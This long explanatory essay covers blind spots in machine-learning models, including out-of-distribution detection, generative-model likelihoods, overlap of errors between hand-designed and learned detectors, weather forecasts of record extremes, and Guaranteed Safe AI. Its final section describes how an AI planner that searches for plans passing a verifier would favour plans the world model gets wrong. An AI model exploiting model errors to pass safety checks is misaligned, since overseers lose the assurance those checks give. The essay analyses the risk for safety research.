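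Another version, called outlier exposure, trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when given an outlier. This improved detection on most of the tests with new classes, but it made the network more than 10 percentage points less accurate on altered images of things it was supposed to recognise.

An ensemble combines several separately trained networks and flags inputs on which they disagree. Li and colleagues point out that such disagreement reflects uncertainty about the weights, which shrinks as the training data grow. Networks trained on unlimited pictures of cats and trucks could all agree on how to classify a dog. The objection is strong in principle, although real ensembles never have unlimited data.

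### When unfamiliar images look more likely

A generative model seems to avoid these problems because it estimates p(x), the probability density of the image itself. A car could leave any low-density image unclassified, which resembles the check on p(o) that the three-class example lacked.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, a model that computes the density exactly. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means the model assigns an image a higher likelihood.

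| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | New photographs of the same kind | 3.464 |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | House numbers | 2.389 |
| Pictures of clothing | New pictures of clothing | 2.958 |
| Pictures of clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |

Each photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, so the gap in the first pair adds up to about 3,300 bits. On average, the model rated pictures of house numbers, which were not in its training data, as vastly more likely than pictures of the kind it was trained on. Averaging five separately trained models changed almost nothing, and two other types of generative model did the same. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate the photographs as more likely.

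Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to pixel statistics. The house numbers have roughly the same average brightness as the photographs but vary less around it, so they sit near the middle of the distribution, where the density is high. Making images greyer raised their likelihood, and images of a single uniform colour scored higher still. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) likewise describes the effect as strongest for data simpler than the training set. This matters for driving because thick fog also makes an image greyer and more uniform, so a density check might rate a foggy street as more normal than a clear one, though these experiments did not include road scenes.

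The result looks less strange in a simple case. If we draw 3,072 independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the list with the highest density is all zeros. But a draw almost never lands near that list, because the region around it has so little volume. The squares of the numbers in a typical list add up to about 3,072, so almost all the probability lies in a thin shell about 55 units from the all-zeros list.

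This suggests checking whether an image's density is typical, instead of whether it is high. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed such a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), and it detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. It works like the innovation test with a lower limit added to the upper one, so a fit that is too good also counts as a warning.

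Li and colleagues object that p(x) is the wrong quantity to use, even if it is estimated perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is unfamiliar depend on p(x|unfamiliar)/p(x), and the training data contain no information about the numerator. In their example, familiar data come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A detector that uses the correct density flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. Flagging only high values gives 0.92, but a detector could learn to do this only with information about where the unfamiliar data lie.

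### What no detector can learn

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved theorems about this difficulty in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. They call detection learnable if some training method, using only familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows. The same method must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

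The first obstacle is overlap, where the same input could come from either a familiar or an unfamiliar source. A detector can avoid all errors on one source by accepting everything or rejecting everything, but no detector can be perfect on both. The best compromise depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur and where they overlap with familiar ones, and neither can be determined from the training data. Detection is therefore not learnable if overlap is possible and the available detectors could be perfect on either source alone.

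Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable even across all non-overlapping cases if three conditions hold. First, for every possible input, the family of detectors contains one that would flag it. Second, there is no limit on how many inputs a detector in the family can accept as familiar. Third, the family has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible combination.

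These conditions are mild, and neural networks of a fixed size typically meet the last one. The underlying problem arises, for example, when a detector is given an image of a child in a dinosaur costume and no such child appears in its training images. The detector should accept the image if costumed children are a rare kind of pedestrian, and flag it if they count as something unknown. The training images can be exactly the same in both cases, so they can't determine which answer is right.

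For fully connected networks in the non-overlapping case, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but the number of possible 224 × 224-pixel colour images with 256 levels per value has more than 362,000 digits, so meeting it is of no practical help.

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be learned under some conditions, for instance when familiar and unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style. Their longer paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the impossibility results to detectors judged by AUC and recommends different methods for different settings instead of one universal detector.

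Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, narrow the gap between the theory and the fairly good results on benchmarks. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable, even if the amount of training data has no fixed limit. But detection becomes learnable if the two always lie at least some fixed distance apart, or if they don't overlap and the density of one changes smoothly.

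Whether road scenes satisfy the distance condition depends on what the detector measures. An elephant in the lane is far from anything in an ordinary driving dataset. A loose wheel differs from a mounted one mainly in its surroundings, so a network trained only to recognise wheels might represent the two almost identically.

### When the signal never arrives

When the channel that would distinguish two states is missing, the distance between their readings is exactly zero. If a glass door gives the same readings open or shut, any score computed from one reading tells the two states apart with an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. This holds whether an engineer wrote the score or a network learned it.

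The missing fact can still show up later through its effects. Suppose a camera can't detect that a road is icy. The car's software commands a deceleration of 5 m/s², but the ice allows only 1 m/s². After half a second, the speed should have fallen by 2.5 m/s, but the wheel and inertial sensors measure a fall of only 0.5 m/s. If the expected error has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, then d² = (2/0.2)² = 100, which is far too large to be normal error. However, the warning arrives only after the car has started braking, when it may already be too close to stop.

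Another sensor can give the warning earlier if it depends on different physics. An ultrasonic sensor bounces sound off the glass and measures 2 m, while the laser passes through and measures 5 m to the wall behind. If their errors are independent with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the test is

d² = (o₁ − o₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²).

With standard deviations of 0.1 m and 0.05 m, d² is 720, so at least one of the sensors is wrong about the nearest obstacle, but d² doesn't show which one. The software still needs a rule for what to do next, and a rule that always uses the laser's reading would drive the robot into the door. A second laser would have given the same reading as the first, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error.

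Disagreement between learned models can reveal other blind spots. Bogdoll compared two models trained on the same task by different methods, and used their disagreements to find failures without any labelled test data. On real driving data, this revealed whole categories of failure, mostly in situations that looked normal, so a detector of unusual scenes would probably have missed them. But if both models receive the same laser readings, their agreement doesn't show whether the laser missed something. Even when the inputs differ, the usefulness of the comparison depends on how often both models fail together.

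### Whether designed models fail more visibly

The innovation test gives hand-designed models an advantage where it applies. Its false-alarm rate follows from stated assumptions, its errors are in metres, and an engineer can check both against recorded data. Scores for detecting unfamiliar images have no comparable guarantee, because their thresholds depend on the unfamiliar images used to test them.

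But a model gets this advantage from predicting readings, whether or not it is hand-designed. The three-class example was hand-designed, yet it spread 100 per cent over its classes as softmax does. A learned model can also make testable predictions. Bogdoll, for example, trained a world model, a network that learns to predict how a scene will develop, on unlabelled camera and lidar data, and used it as a standard of normality for detecting anomalies. The difficulty is the size of the input. A filter for a position needs a covariance with three separate numbers, while one for the raw values of a 224 × 224 colour image would need about 11 billion. Developers therefore have to compress the image or rely on a learned density, which brings back the problems with features and likelihoods.

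A model's failures are also easier to detect when its predictions are more specific. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters, which many datasets lack, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. Suppose a rider passes at 20 km/h. A filter that estimates each object's speed freely will follow the rider, and the test will pass. If its designers had limited pedestrians to 3 m/s, the predicted position would fall about 0.26 m further behind the rider between readings, at ten readings a second. With the same correction of one fifth as before, the innovation would settle at about 1.3 m, more than three times an expected error of 0.4 m. But the stricter filter would also raise an alarm for every fast runner.

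With both kinds of model, engineers must therefore trade missed warnings against false alarms, and a warning is useful only if the rest of the system responds to it. In Tempe, Uber's hand-written software kept changing an object's class, which is one of the clearest signs of a poor fit, but it responded by deleting the object's history. Abrecht and colleagues point out that some risk from unknown situations remains in any automated driving system, whether or not it uses neural networks. The safety standard ISO 21448 accordingly requires developers to keep monitoring their vehicles in the field, where people may notice failures that the car's own tests missed.

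## Hand-designed and learned models compared on the same task

One model can reveal another's blind spot only if it doesn't share it. Two detectors that each miss 5 per cent of pedestrians might miss the same people or entirely different ones. Researchers can therefore test whether hand-designed and learned models fail in different ways by running both on the same cases and measuring how much their misses overlap.

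### How often both models miss

Let M₁ be 1 if the first model misses a case and 0 if it doesn't, and define M₂ in the same way for the second model. Their averages are the miss rates p and q. The chance that both miss is the average of M₁M₂, which equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation r times the two standard deviations, and M₁ has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). So

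P(both miss) = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q)).

With two miss rates of 5 per cent, the result depends almost entirely on r:

| Correlation r | Both miss | Share of one model's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 67% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

In the earlier example of 100 facts, the hand-designed model missed ten, the learned model missed six, and both missed four of the same facts. Chance alone would produce an overlap of 0.6 facts on average, and the formula gives r = 0.48.

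Two models can have correlated misses without sharing any design flaw. Suppose a tenth of pedestrians appear in fog, and each model misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in clear weather and 41 per cent in fog, or 5 per cent overall. Suppose also that the models' misses are independent within each weather condition. Both models still miss the same pedestrian in 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.7 per cent of cases, which corresponds to a correlation of r = 0.3, because fog is hard for both. The joint miss rate is 17 per cent in fog but only 0.01 per cent in clear weather, so an engineer who measured it on clear days and assumed that it held in fog would badly underestimate the danger.

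A car achieves the joint miss rate only if it brakes whenever either model detects something, but it then also brakes for both models' false alarms. If it brakes only when both models detect something, it misses everything that either one misses, which is 9.75 per cent if their misses are independent.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a related measure, which they call error consistency. It starts with c_obs, the share of cases that two observers both get right or both get wrong. Two accurate observers agree on most cases by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement to expect from independent observers with accuracies a and b:

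c_exp = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), and κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

This is Cohen's kappa (κ), which social scientists use to compare people's ratings. It is 0 when the observers agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they are right and wrong on exactly the same cases. If their miss rates are equal, κ equals r in the formula above.

The researchers compared people with sixteen standard image networks on ordinary photographs, line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. On line drawings, the most similar pair of networks had a κ of 0.793, although one had 121 layers and the other 18. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the average κ was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network.

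If those values held at a miss rate of 5 per cent, the two networks would miss the same 4.0 per cent of cases, while a person and ResNet-50 would miss the same 0.6 per cent. The real miss rates on these strange pictures were much higher, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show why a second network may be a poor check on the first. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that combining such networks may be less effective than people hope. All the networks had learned from ImageNet, which may explain much of their agreement.

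These results don't show how a hand-designed detector would compare, since people are not hand-designed models. A low κ also doesn't indicate quality, because a detector that guesses at random has a κ of about 0 with every other detector. Nor does κ reflect which wrong answer a model gives. If one model labels a pedestrian a pole and the other labels her a cyclist, this counts as agreement, though a car that compared the two labels would detect the conflict.

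### Fragments of neurons

*Learned versus Hand-Designed Feature Representations for 3d Agglomeration* (Bogovic, Huang and Jain, 2013) is an unusually direct early comparison. To map a brain, software first cuts electron microscope images into small fragments, then decides which neighbouring fragments belong to the same neuron. People labelled about 14,500 pairs of fragments from a fruit fly's brain for training, and 14,829 pairs from a separate block of tissue for testing.

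The hand-designed model used 363 numbers describing the two fragments and the boundary between them, such as their volumes, the angles between them, and how far a straight line could travel from one into the other. An end-to-end network received the raw image values, a map of likely cell boundaries and the outlines of the fragments. A third model learned features by reconstructing small, unlabeled patches of the data, then used those features to classify the pairs of fragments.

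| Features | Test accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Six simple boundary measurements | 80.9% | 0.905 |
| All 363 hand-designed numbers | 92.3% | 0.976 |
| End-to-end, with the training set enlarged | 86.4% | 0.946 |
| Learned without labels, with the training set enlarged | 91.6% | 0.974 |
| Hand-designed and end-to-end together | 92.1% | 0.977 |
| Hand-designed and learned without labels together | 92.2% | 0.977 |

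The end-to-end network had too few training examples. It classified every training pair correctly but only about 85 per cent of the test pairs. The researchers then rotated, reflected and shifted the training data to produce 12.6 million examples, which raised test accuracy by one or two percentage points. This result supports hand-designed features when labels are scarce, but it is weak evidence about networks trained on far more data.

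The two kinds of model were also less separate than the paper's title suggests, because each used elements of the other approach. The hand-designed features relied on a boundary map that a learned network had produced. The features learned without labels became competitive only after people programmed the software to average them over the region between the two fragments, which raised accuracy from 88.9 to 91.2 per cent.

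A shared early stage can also give both kinds of model the same blind spot. In 15 of the 50 confident errors the researchers inspected, an earlier stage had produced a fragment that overlapped more than one real object. Neither hand-designed nor learned features can repair that mistake.

### Leaking chips and matching photographs

Hardware testers compare hand-designed and learned models on side channels, such as a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, which can reveal something about the data the chip is processing. Testers measure how much these signals reveal. The traditional statistical method, called a template, assumes that readings follow a normal distribution whose mean depends on the value being processed, and testers fit the distribution's parameters to recordings. A neural network learns the relation between readings and values without testers specifying its form.

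ASCAD, a public collection of recordings from a microcontroller, lets researchers compare templates and neural networks on the same data. Convolutional networks have the clearest advantage on versions in which the recordings are randomly shifted in time. A template uses fixed moments in the recording, so a shift moves the signal out of place, whereas convolution applies the same filter at every moment. But the standard training and test recordings come from one device, and networks trained on one chip lose accuracy on a second chip of the same type because manufacturing and measurement conditions differ slightly. Templates have this problem too, so the loss alone doesn't favour the hand-designed method. Training on several chips reduces the loss, much as Thompson proposed for his evolved circuits.

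Hand-designed features stayed competitive longer in image matching than in computer vision generally. The task is to find points in two photographs that show the same physical spot, for example to reconstruct a building in three dimensions. In 2017, Schönberger, Hardmeier and colleagues compared the hand-designed descriptor SIFT and its refinements with learned descriptors. The best hand-designed descriptors matched or outperformed the learned ones at reconstruction, and the learned ones varied more between datasets. In *Image Matching across Wide Baselines* (2020), Jin, Mishkin and colleagues found that properly tuned classical methods could still beat methods thought to be better. Some of the reported advantage of learning had come from comparing a carefully tuned network with SIFT at its default settings.

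Newer learned matchers perform much better on standard benchmarks, so these results no longer describe the best systems. But they show that unequal tuning can distort a comparison. Learned matchers can still lose accuracy on kinds of scenes missing from their training data.

### Weather records

The most extensive comparison comes from weather forecasting. Like the cyclone experiment described earlier, it tests forecasting rather than perception. But unlike most tests of perception, it compares both kinds of model on the same cases, draws on a long historical record and includes a strong hand-designed competitor. People wrote the equations in the physics-based models, while the learned models' rules came from training on past weather.

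Zhang, Fischer and colleagues argued in a 2025 preprint, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, that hand-designed models forecast unprecedented events better than learned ones. The journal version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), compares three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For each location and calendar month, the researchers found the most extreme temperatures and wind speeds between 1979 and 2017, then collected the cases in 2020 that broke those records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. These cases represent far fewer separate events, because neighbouring locations often broke records in the same heatwave or storm.

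Over all land forecasts for 2020, the learned models had lower average errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. In record-breaking cases, HRES had lower errors at almost every lead time, particularly in the first few days. The learned models predicted hot records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2018 and concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation. The experiment in which strong cyclones were removed from the training data also supports this conclusion.

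Part of the underestimation, however, comes from the training objective. Training on squared error rewards a model for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that, given today's information, tomorrow's temperature has a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the record is 40°C. The best forecast under squared error is 38°C. The temperature exceeds the record on 16 per cent of such days and averages 41.1°C on those days, so a perfect forecast of the mean is about 3 degrees too low. On days above 42°C, it is 4.7 degrees too low on average. The error grows with the margin above the record even when the forecast is based on the true distribution.

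This doesn't fully explain why HRES did better. HRES predicts one possible course of the weather instead of an average, so it will sometimes predict a record, but a random draw from the same distribution would also average 38°C on the days when the record fell. HRES must have used better information about those days, predicted extremes too often, or benefited from the way the researchers scored it.

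### Misses and false alarms

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found evidence of the tendency to predict extremes too often, at least for heat. Their team includes the lead author of the study of records. They compared HRES with three learned models on records in 2022, scored all four against the same data, and combined forecasts made one to ten days ahead. The table gives the share of records each model missed and the share of its predicted records that didn't happen.

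| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false | Cold: missed | Cold: false | Wind: missed | Wind: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 46.9% | 65.1% | 48.7% | 45.7% | 62.3% | 62.1% |
| GraphCast | 69.9% | 49.8% | 69.7% | 37.1% | 91.3% | 68.1% |
| Aurora | 73.2% | 29.4% | 64.7% | 22.3% | 90.2% | 36.0% |
| Pangu-Weather | 81.6% | 49.8% | 94.5% | 42.6% | 95.8% | 76.5% |

HRES missed the fewest records of every kind. For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES predicted 152, with 47 misses and 99 false alarms, while Aurora predicted 38, with 73 misses and 11 false alarms. HRES is therefore the better choice for heat if a missed record does more harm than about 3.3 false alarms, and Aurora is better if it does less.

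The scoring rule also determines how heavily false alarms count against misses, often implicitly. If researchers score only the cases where a record was broken, false alarms are not counted, and HRES scores best. Biegert and colleagues also used a weighted squared error that penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, and on that score all three learned models beat HRES at longer ranges. When they measured the forecasts' information content separately from their calibration, all four models had roughly the same amount of information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) is more favourable to learned models, finding that GraphCast and Fuxi were usually the most informative about extremes after each model's forecasts were adjusted in the same way. That adjustment uses the test data, so the result shows what the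 forecasts could achieve, not what a forecaster would have had at the time.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

A forecaster can avoid the problem of averaging by using an ensemble, a set of many forecasts from one system that together represent the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two learned ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, both with and without a statistical correction fitted to its past errors.

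| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39 to 45% | Baseline |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 9 to 17% | 24% |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 11 to 21% | 21% |
| Physics-based, with fitted correction | 9 to 16% | 14% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if it wasn't), so it penalises both misses and false alarms. On this evidence, the failure on heat records is limited to learned models that predict a single average.

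Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four learned ensembles in *Beyond the record* and found a similar advantage in forecasts two days ahead. On a score that combines the probability and size of a record, the learned ensembles improved on the physics-based one by 18 to 34 per cent for heat and 34 to 41 per cent for cold. For wind, three improved on it by 16 to 19 per cent, but GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was 29 per cent worse.

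A closer analysis weakens the result for heat. About 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases where no record was broken, because it assigned lower probabilities to records that didn't occur. When heat records were broken, its forecasts were 3 per cent worse than the physics-based ones by a standard measure of the whole forecast. For cold, the learned ensembles also did better on the most extreme records that occurred. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but performance on the records that do occur matters more when looking for blind spots.

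The choice of reference data matters as much as the choice of score. Researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction of the weather because nobody measures it everywhere. When Van Velthoven and colleagues replaced ERA5, on which most of the learned models had trained, with the European Centre's operational analysis, three of the four learned ensembles generally became worse than the physics-based one at predicting heat records, though they still did better on records broken by larger margins. WeatherNext 2, which had also trained on the operational analysis, didn't have this problem on ordinary temperature forecasts. The same switch reversed the ranking of single-valued temperature forecasts for 2020. Wind was the only variable for which HRES kept its lower error on observed records with either reference, so it is the best remaining evidence that physics-based models extrapolate better.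 Wessel and colleagues checked their results against weather stations, which don't depend on either reconstruction, and the learned ensembles still did better on heat.

Learned models don't always perform better on average. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, found that before any statistical correction, the European Centre's physics-based ensemble was substantially better than its learned ensemble at every forecast range they studied.

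### Whether the misses overlap

The comparisons say much more about how often each kind of model misses than about whether the two miss the same cases.

| Task | Better on familiar inputs | Better on unfamiliar inputs | Overlap between the two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fragments | About equal, but hand-designed beats end-to-end | Not tested | Unknown, but they share errors from an earlier stage |
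| Chip leakage | Learned, especially on shifted recordings | Unclear, since both lose accuracy on a second chip | Unknown |
| Image matching | Hand-designed and learned about equal in 2017, learned now | Mixed | Unknown |
| Weather, single forecasts | Learned, mostly | Physics-based misses fewer records but often raises more false alarms | Probably partial |
| Weather, ensembles | Learned, with exceptions | Learned for heat and cold, mixed for wind | Unknown |

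Zhang and colleagues report that the learned weather models' predictions of records correlate with one another, and infer that these models tend to make errors on the same events. But predictions can correlate even when models miss records independently of each other. If two such models each predict half of all records and raise no false alarms, their predictions have a correlation of about 0.5, because both predict records only when records occur. To find out whether the misses overlap, researchers would have to count how many records both models missed.

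The clearest sign that the two kinds of model fail on different cases comes from a study by He and colleagues (2022). According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, their learned models were more accurate on average in the United States than a group of numerical models. But the learned models' largest failures were concentrated in cold waves, which the numerical models predicted fairly well. Choosing by average accuracy alone would have meant replacing the numerical models and losing their better forecasts of cold waves.

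### What combining the two kinds gains

If two forecasts x₁ and x₂ of the same quantity y disagree, their average is better than they are on average:

((x₁ + x₂)/2 − y)² = ½(x₁ − y)² + ½(x₂ − y)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

Suppose one forecast is 3 degrees too high and the other is 1 degree too low. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, with a mean of 5. The forecasts differ by 4 degrees, so the last term subtracts 4, and the squared error of the average is 1. If both were 3 degrees too high, the last term would be zero and averaging would not reduce the error. The average can still be worse than the better forecast, for instance when one is exactly right and the other is 4 degrees off.

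*Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) applies a similar decomposition to whole ensembles. The researchers blended a physics-based ensemble for the United Kingdom with either the European Centre's physics-based ensemble or its learned one. The spread of the forecasts matched their typical error better in the blend with the learned ensemble. The researchers attribute this partly to complementary errors and partly to the learned ensemble's greater accuracy on its own, so the improvement doesn't measure the value of diversity alone. Kocsis and Baran ranked the European Centre's physics-based ensemble above its learned one, which suggests that the benefit may depend on the version, the region and the forecast's purpose.

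Developers can also connect the two kinds of model more closely. *WP-MIP* (2026), a comparison organised by the World Meteorological Organization, includes hybrids in which a learned forecast guides a physics-based model. It describes the purely learned forecasts as highly accurate over ten days but unphysically smooth, and reports that the hybrids benefit from both components. The fitted correction that Wessel and colleagues tested is a simpler hybrid. It cut the share of heat records beyond the whole physics-based ensemble from about 40 per cent to between 9 and 16 per cent. But it overcorrected, since only 72 records occurred for every 100 its probabilities implied. Part of the drop in misses therefore came from warning more often, not from better predicting when a record would occur.

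The brain-tissue study's results are less encouraging. According to its abstract, combining learned and hand-designed features gives the highest accuracy, but the combined models in the table above are 0.1 to 0.2 points less accurate than the full hand-designed set and only about 0.001 better in AUC. With 14,829 test pairs, differences this small could be due to chance. To save computation, Bogovic and colleagues also left the most demanding hand-designed features out of the combined models. A supplementary table gives an accuracy of only 91.0 per cent for what appears to be the full hand-designed set, and compared with that figure, the combined models would be about one point more accurate. Adding the hand-designed features helped the end-to-end network much more clearly, raising its accuracy from 86.4 to 92.1 per cent.

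HRES missed 46.9 per cent of the heat records and Aurora missed 73.2 per cent. If a forecaster issued a warning whenever either model predicted a record, the combined miss rate would be between 20 and 47 per cent, or 34 per cent if the models' misses were independent. Counting the records that both models missed would give the exact rate. The combined warnings would raise the number of false alarms per 100 records from 99 to at most 110. A forecaster could also reduce misses by lowering the threshold for HRES alone, so a fair test would compare its misses with the pair's at the same number of false alarms.

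## What follows for safety arguments that rely on a model of the world

Counting the misses that two models share gives a failure rate for the kinds of cases someone has tested. For AI systems that could do great harm, some researchers instead want to build a mathematical model of the world and prove that a system's actions are safe within it. Such a proof would not account for any fact missing from the model.

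Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testing alone can't give enough confidence. If a car drives a million miles without help from its test driver, they write, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. But conditions may change, for instance if other drivers get used to driverless cars and become more aggressive around them. The inference is also a little generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about three million failure-free miles.

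### A model, a specification and a verifier

The proposed alternative has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification within the model, and produces a proof or a bound that others can check. For a car, the world model might contain the positions and possible movements of everything nearby, and the specification might cap the chance of hitting a person.

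Suppose the verifier shows that the chance of harm is at most δ while the model holds, and let η be the chance that reality departs from the model. Then

P(harm) ≤ δ + η.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy proved safe in that model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A car that updates its plan ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in a million, a perfect proof guarantees only a 96.5 per cent chance of safety for that hour. Better verification reduces the risk of failure within the model, but not the risk that the model is wrong. A blind spot makes that second risk hard to estimate because nobody knows which errors to count.

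The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers run from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing to level 9, a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Specifications run from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything people want in every context. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula. Neural networks that nobody has interpreted connect its terms, such as "pedestrian", to the world, so a proof about pedestrians covers only what the networks classify as pedestrians.

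### Six levels of world model

The levels for world models are the most relevant to blind spots.

| Level | World model | What it gains | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and code | No written list to leave things off | Anything, since nobody can check the assumptions |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Can register signals that nobody listed | Whatever its data and objective left out, which nobody can read off |
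| 2 | A learned model that generates causal models and gives each a probability | Keeps several explanations open, and people can test whether it takes their own theories seriously | Causes outside the theories that people use for the test |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps machine-written, that experts audit in full | An expert can notice a missing cause | Whatever all the experts overlook |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law | Simplifying can't silently drop a known physical effect | Facts about what is present and where |
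| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | No assumption about the world can be wrong | Most outcomes people care about, because few useful specifications qualify |

Levels 0 and 5 both do without a world model, for opposite reasons. The rule "never brake harder than 7 m/s²" needs no model because a car can obey it in every possible world. That isn't true of "never hit anyone", since in some worlds a person falls from a bridge just in front of the car.

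Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a gap in Level 4. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure. Similarly, nobody can tell from the laws of motion whether a wheel is lying in the road past the next bend.

The paper places hand-written world models at level 4 or 5, citing controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars, but a hand-written model doesn't reach that level without the verification. Uber's hand-written rules treated an object of class "other" as stationary. A verifier that accepted those rules could have correctly proved that a planned path avoided every object in the model, even though the car drove into a woman who was walking.

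Human behaviour is too complicated to predict in a readable model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must check. Suppose the model lets anyone near the road move in any direction at up to 3 m/s. It needs no category for crossing mid-block, so it avoids the gap in Uber's rules. But someone standing 2 m from the car's path could enter it within 0.67 seconds, and a car that brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in that time only if it is travelling at about 10 mph or less. A car that had to be stationary before anyone could step in front of it would therefore have to drive very slowly past every bus stop. The 3 m/s limit is also an assumption, and it is false for someone riding an electric scooter at 20 km/h (5.6 m/s).

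### Channels outside the proof

Andrew Dickson makes the general objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one of the two critiques that Ammann considers most substantive (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025). Dickson's example is NASA's Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified that its onboard software would run as designed, but they proved nothing about the physical landing or about a short circuit that might stop the computer.

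A proof covers only the channels in the model, and a side channel is by definition outside it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program accesses rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory changes only when a program writes to it does not rule out this attack.

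Side channels are more dangerous when something is searching for them, as with the evolved circuits that scored well by amplifying radio signals. An AI system that searches for plans that pass the verifier will also find plans that pass because the model is wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, describes this as a known failure, in which optimisation favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model is badly wrong about one plan in 10,000, and those plans look better than all the others. A planner that picks a plan at random will rarely choose one of them, but a planner that compares 100,000 plans and takes the best-looking one almost certainly will. An ε measured on ordinary behaviour can therefore be far too low for a system that optimises against the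 model.

Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replies that a safe model doesn't have to be exact. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature. Engineers call this a sound overapproximation, meaning that the model allows everything that can happen and perhaps more. This answers the complaint that models are imprecise, but it is a weaker answer to side channels, because the designers still have to know which quantities to bound.

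Steve Omohundro, another co-author, gives a better answer in a comment on Ammann's post. Engineers can design systems for which a simple model is enough, so they don't have to model the world as they find it. Dickson had argued that nobody should expect machines that provably can't make dangerous DNA, because the proof would need a model of human biology. Omohundro replies that the machine could refuse any sequence missing from a list that a safety board had approved. The proof would then be about the machine's check of the list, although the board could still approve a dangerous sequence by mistake. Similarly, the manager of the robot's building could stick opaque film on the glass door at the height of the laser, and a model without glass would then be accurate.

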